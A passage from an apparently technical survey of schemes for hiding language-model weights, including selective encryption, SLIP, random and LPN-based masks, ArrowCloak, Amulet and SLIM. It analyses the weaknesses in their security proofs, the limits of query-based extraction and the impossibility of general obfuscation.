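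Researchers run experiments on selective encryption to estimate the first term on the right, which is unknown. The simple guesses that Rizomiliotis and colleagues tested give only a lower limit on it.

To get a bound, the owner has to assume that a thief could obtain weights as useful as the visible ones without the protected model. This is true in at least one case, when the owner leaves a public base model unchanged, puts all the fine-tuning into a separate set of weights, and encrypts that whole set. Anyone can download the weights that remain visible, so the bound for full encryption applies.

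### SLIP and the "safe" division

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar assumption for models that are not public. The Microsoft design splits a model between a trusted machine and a customer's machine. Like LoREnc, it keeps the largest components of selected weight tables secret and exposes the rest. In tests on three language models, removing fewer than ten components from certain layers in a single block raised perplexity from around 10 to thousands.

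Refael and colleagues call a division safe if the exposed weights give an attacker practically no help. Formally, for every attacker who has the exposed weights and can query the model, there must be another who can only query it but still makes a copy with about the same average loss. Their security theorem assumes the division is safe. They hypothesise that every large language model has a safe division, and give some supporting evidence.

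Results from Refael and colleagues show that some ways of dividing a model between a trusted machine and an exposed part are unsafe. If the trusted machine keeps only the largest component of a table of weights, an attacker can recover that component by solving linear equations from a few queries. Refael and colleagues also fine-tuned the exposed part of Phi-2, a small language model, on public data. They report that this restored only limited performance, and that it restored less when less of the model was exposed. This suggests that exposed weights help an attacker when there are enough of them.

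SLIP's security proof covers the messages between the two machines. The trusted machine masks each layer's input with fresh random numbers, using wrap-around arithmetic. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) proves that these messages reveal nothing further about the secret weights. The proof uses a simulator, a program that imitates everything the customer's machine sees. The simulator is given the user's input, the final answer and the exposed weights, and it replaces every masked message with random numbers. The customer's machine cannot distinguish these numbers from the real messages, so the real messages cannot contain anything useful. But because the simulator is given the exposed weights, the proof does not limit what an attacker can learn from them.

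The 2024 procedure for a whole network can also expose the weights of a divided layer that lies between two undivided ones. The customer's machine supplies the layer's input and receives its output, both unmasked, and enough of these pairs would reveal the weights. Jain and colleagues prevent this by masking the messages between all the layers.

### Adding a random number to every weight

A full random mask, which exposes W + R instead of W, can hide the weights without depending on a safe division or a cipher. Suppose each weight is a digit from 0 to 9 and addition wraps around at 10. If the mask is equally likely to be any digit, so is the exposed number, whatever the weight, and an attacker cannot tell a 3 from an 8 with any amount of computing power. If the system also hides the layer's inputs and outputs, the exposed table therefore adds nothing to the black-box reference.

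This proof does not carry over to ordinary decimal arithmetic, because no distribution makes every real number equally likely. Zhou and colleagues' example draws R from a bell curve. If its standard deviation is σ, a tester who has to decide which of two known weight tables lies behind the mask has an advantage of about

d / (2.5σ)

when this number is small. Here d is the distance between the tables, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences. With σ = 1, two tables that differ by 0.02 in a single weight are almost indistinguishable, with an advantage of 0.8%. But if all 16.8 million weights in a large table differ by 0.02, d is about 82 and the tester is practically always right. Raising σ to 1,000 cuts the advantage to about 3%, but a mask that large can destroy small weights when the computer rounds.

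Telling two known tables apart is much easier than recovering unknown weights, so this is not an attack in itself. However, an attacker who sees the same weights under many different bell-curve masks can average the masked versions to reduce the noise. With σ = 1, averaging 2,500 versions reduces it to 0.02, about the size of a typical weight. Averaging does not help against a uniform mask with wrap-around arithmetic.

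Converting a model to whole numbers for this kind of arithmetic need not reduce its accuracy much. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) did this to hide users' prompts from a server that runs a public model. Perplexity changed by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and by 0.2% for Llama 4, which has 400 billion weights.

Removing the mask is still the main obstacle, because calculating xR in the trusted execution environment (TEE) takes as much work as calculating xW.

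Braverman and Newman (2025), in *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server*, found a way to reduce this cost. They use a mask that looks random but has a secret structure that makes multiplication fast. In a simple version, the mask is

R = LM + S

where L is a tall, narrow table, M is a short, wide one, and S is mostly zeros. The TEE computes (xL)M + xS instead of multiplying by the whole of R. The security depends on an assumption called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), which states that nobody can efficiently distinguish such a mask from random numbers if LM has a high enough rank and S has enough nonzero entries. Under this assumption, the thief's accuracy has the same bound as with full encryption.

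Collapse removes masks made from the same two components, but those masks have a very low rank. An attacker who knows L can try to pick as many rows as the rank, all where S is zero, and solve for the rest. With rank 8 and 1% nonzero entries, a random choice works 92% of the time. With rank 512 and 20% nonzero entries, it works less than once in 10⁴⁹ tries. But for a table with 4,096 rows and columns, correcting the stronger mask takes about 7.6 million multiplications, or 45% of the original work. Braverman and Newman apply the construction recursively to save more work, and the savings grow with the size of the table.

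MOSAIC, a 2026 system by Chiang and colleagues, uses related methods to hide both the model and the user's input. According to Merbaum and colleagues, it relies on LPN and a similar problem called Learning with Errors (LWE), and adds a little noise to the results. With Qwen2.5-72B, its trusted side takes 43 milliseconds per generated token. That is fast enough for practical use, but the test ran on data-centre GPUs, with three untrusted GPUs doing most of the computation, and a phone's TEE is far weaker.

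Researchers are still looking for masks that need less computation. *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields* (2026) considers tables built by repeatedly adding a multiple of one row to another. These tables would be simple and fast to use, but no one yet knows whether a few of these steps are enough to make a table look random.

### ArrowCloak and Learning with Errors

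ArrowCloak's designers also appealed to LWE. In this problem, an attacker receives a table A of uniformly random whole numbers and a list

b = As + e

where s is secret, e contains small random errors, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit. The attacker has to find s, which cryptographers believe is infeasible at suitable sizes.

ArrowCloak's weights satisfy an equation that looks similar. The public weights replace b, the obfuscated weights replace A, and the inverse of the secret alteration replaces s. The errors are the differences between the public and fine-tuned weights. In 2026, Liu and colleagues found three faults in this argument.

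First, the argument runs in the wrong direction. To show that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, its designers had to show that a method for breaking ArrowCloak would also solve LWE. They showed only that ArrowCloak can be written as an LWE problem, but an easy problem can often be written as a case of a hard one. For example, x + 3 = 5 is easy to solve, even though it is a polynomial equation in whole numbers and no program can solve all such equations.

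Second, the equation no longer holds after the weights become whole numbers. For example, multiplying every number in 0.5 = 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 by 1,000 makes the left side 500 but the right side 200 × 2,000 + 100, or 400,100, because the product contains the factor of 1,000 twice. Wrapping the numbers around does not correct this. Without wrap-around, a version of LWE in ordinary whole numbers is often easy to solve with standard statistics.

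The third fault is that the numbers do not have the distributions that LWE requires. A should be uniformly random and e should be independent of it, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the same fine-tuned weights. The designers checked that the errors' own distribution was suitable, but not how the errors related to the rest of the equation.

These faults remove the evidence that ArrowCloak is secure, but they don't show how to break it. Liu and colleagues showed that separately with ArrowRevelio.

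### Amulet and SLIM

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, claim a stronger result, that the obfuscated weights contain no information about the originals. Their TEE multiplies each weight table on both sides by secret tables that have inverses, so the GPU receives

W′ = Q⁻¹WS

The next layer's alteration cancels S, so the GPU can run the whole network without returning to the TEE between layers. The TEE only disguises the input and recovers the answer. Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model on a GPU, and its classification accuracy was unchanged.

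Multiplying by tables with inverses never changes the rank, so a thief can find the original table's rank from the exposed one. The proof's claim that any original could have produced any exposed table, given suitable values of Q and S, is therefore not quite true. More importantly, the possible originals are not necessarily equally likely. The proof assumes that Q and S are uniformly distributed over all tables with inverses, which is impossible with real numbers. The design instead draws their entries from between −1 and 1.

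The problem is easiest to see with a single weight w, which becomes ws/q. The exposed number has an absolute value above 1 99.5% of the time if w is 100, but only 0.5% of the time if w is 0.01. It therefore reveals a good deal about the size of the weight.

A better choice of random numbers would not repair the proof, because different tables share masks. In an attention layer, Amulet exposes two tables, N⁻¹VS and S⁻¹ON, where V and O are original weights. Multiplying them together cancels S and leaves

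N⁻¹(VO)N

This product has the same diagonal sum as VO, whatever N is, so a thief learns the exact diagonal sum of the secret VO weights. For example, if VO has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and N has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the product has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and both diagonals sum to 5.

The thief might learn much more if the base model is public. An attention layer has several parallel parts, called heads, and each gives a product of this kind with the same N. The thief could use the public weights to estimate V and O, then solve linear equations for N. Mao and colleagues do not report testing this attack. They compare the overall distributions of the original and obfuscated weights, which look very different, but that comparison would not reveal the shared masks.

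*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also lets data pass through several obfuscated layers before returning to the TEE. It mixes the weights using Householder matrices, which reflect a list of numbers as a mirror would, and then reorders the weights. Its reported speed is up to 13.8 times that of earlier obfuscation schemes. The abstract bases its claim of "robust security guarantees" on evaluations, which can show resistance to particular attacks but cannot establish a bound on an unauthorised user's performance.

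Reflections and reorderings also leave some properties of a table unchanged. For example, a reflection can turn (3, 4) into (5, 0), but its length stays 5. Any combination of reflections and reorderings preserves all of a table's singular values, the sizes of its components. If SLIM alters the weights only in these ways, a thief can calculate the singular values exactly and compare them with those of public models.

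### Imitation through queries

None of these proofs covers an attacker who trains an imitation on the model's answers. Mao and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee, and Refael and colleagues know of no rigorous defence against them. Owners can add noise to the answers or limit the number of queries.

Limiting queries bounds how much information an attacker receives, but does little to bound the accuracy of the copy. An answer that lists ten probabilities as 32-bit numbers contains at most 320 bits, so 250 answers contain at most 80,000 bits, far too few to specify millions of weights. But an attacker needs only some set of weights that works, not the original ones, and Jagielski and colleagues made a copy with 88% accuracy using 250 answers and a supply of unlabelled images.

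For some networks, queries can also reveal the weights. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Canales-Martínez, Shamir and others that recovers certain networks in polynomial time. An unauthorised user with only black-box access can then come close to the original accuracy, so proving that the protected file gives them nothing more is of little help to the owner.

### The impossibility of general obfuscation

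An ideal obfuscator would turn a model into a program that anyone could run but that revealed no more than its answers do. In 2001, Barak and co-authors proved that no method can do this for every program. Their proof uses two programs that share a secret password and a secret reply. Program C returns the reply if the user enters the password, and zero otherwise. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on the password, and returns 1 if the result is the secret reply.

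Someone who can only query the two programs will almost certainly not guess the password, so they cannot distinguish C from a program that always returns zero. But someone who has the code for both can run D on C's code and get 1. This works however well the code is disguised, because a disguised C must still behave like C. Barak and co-authors then combined the two into a single program that no method can fully obfuscate.

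The proof uses programs designed to be impossible to obfuscate, so the result does not show that neural networks are impossible to obfuscate. It also does not apply to encrypted files, which nobody can run without the key, or to systems that keep a secret in a TEE. Weaker forms of obfuscation remain possible. One, indistinguishability obfuscation, makes any two programs of the same size look alike if they always give the same answers. It could hide which of several equivalent sets of weights the owner used, but it does not guarantee that a thief cannot extract a working set.

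Current methods are also far too slow. Jain and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate for a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1. Obfuscating it would take 23.5 minutes, and the obfuscated program would be 11.6 GB and take 77 seconds per run. Even a fast and perfect obfuscator would not restrict use unless the owner also built in a key check.
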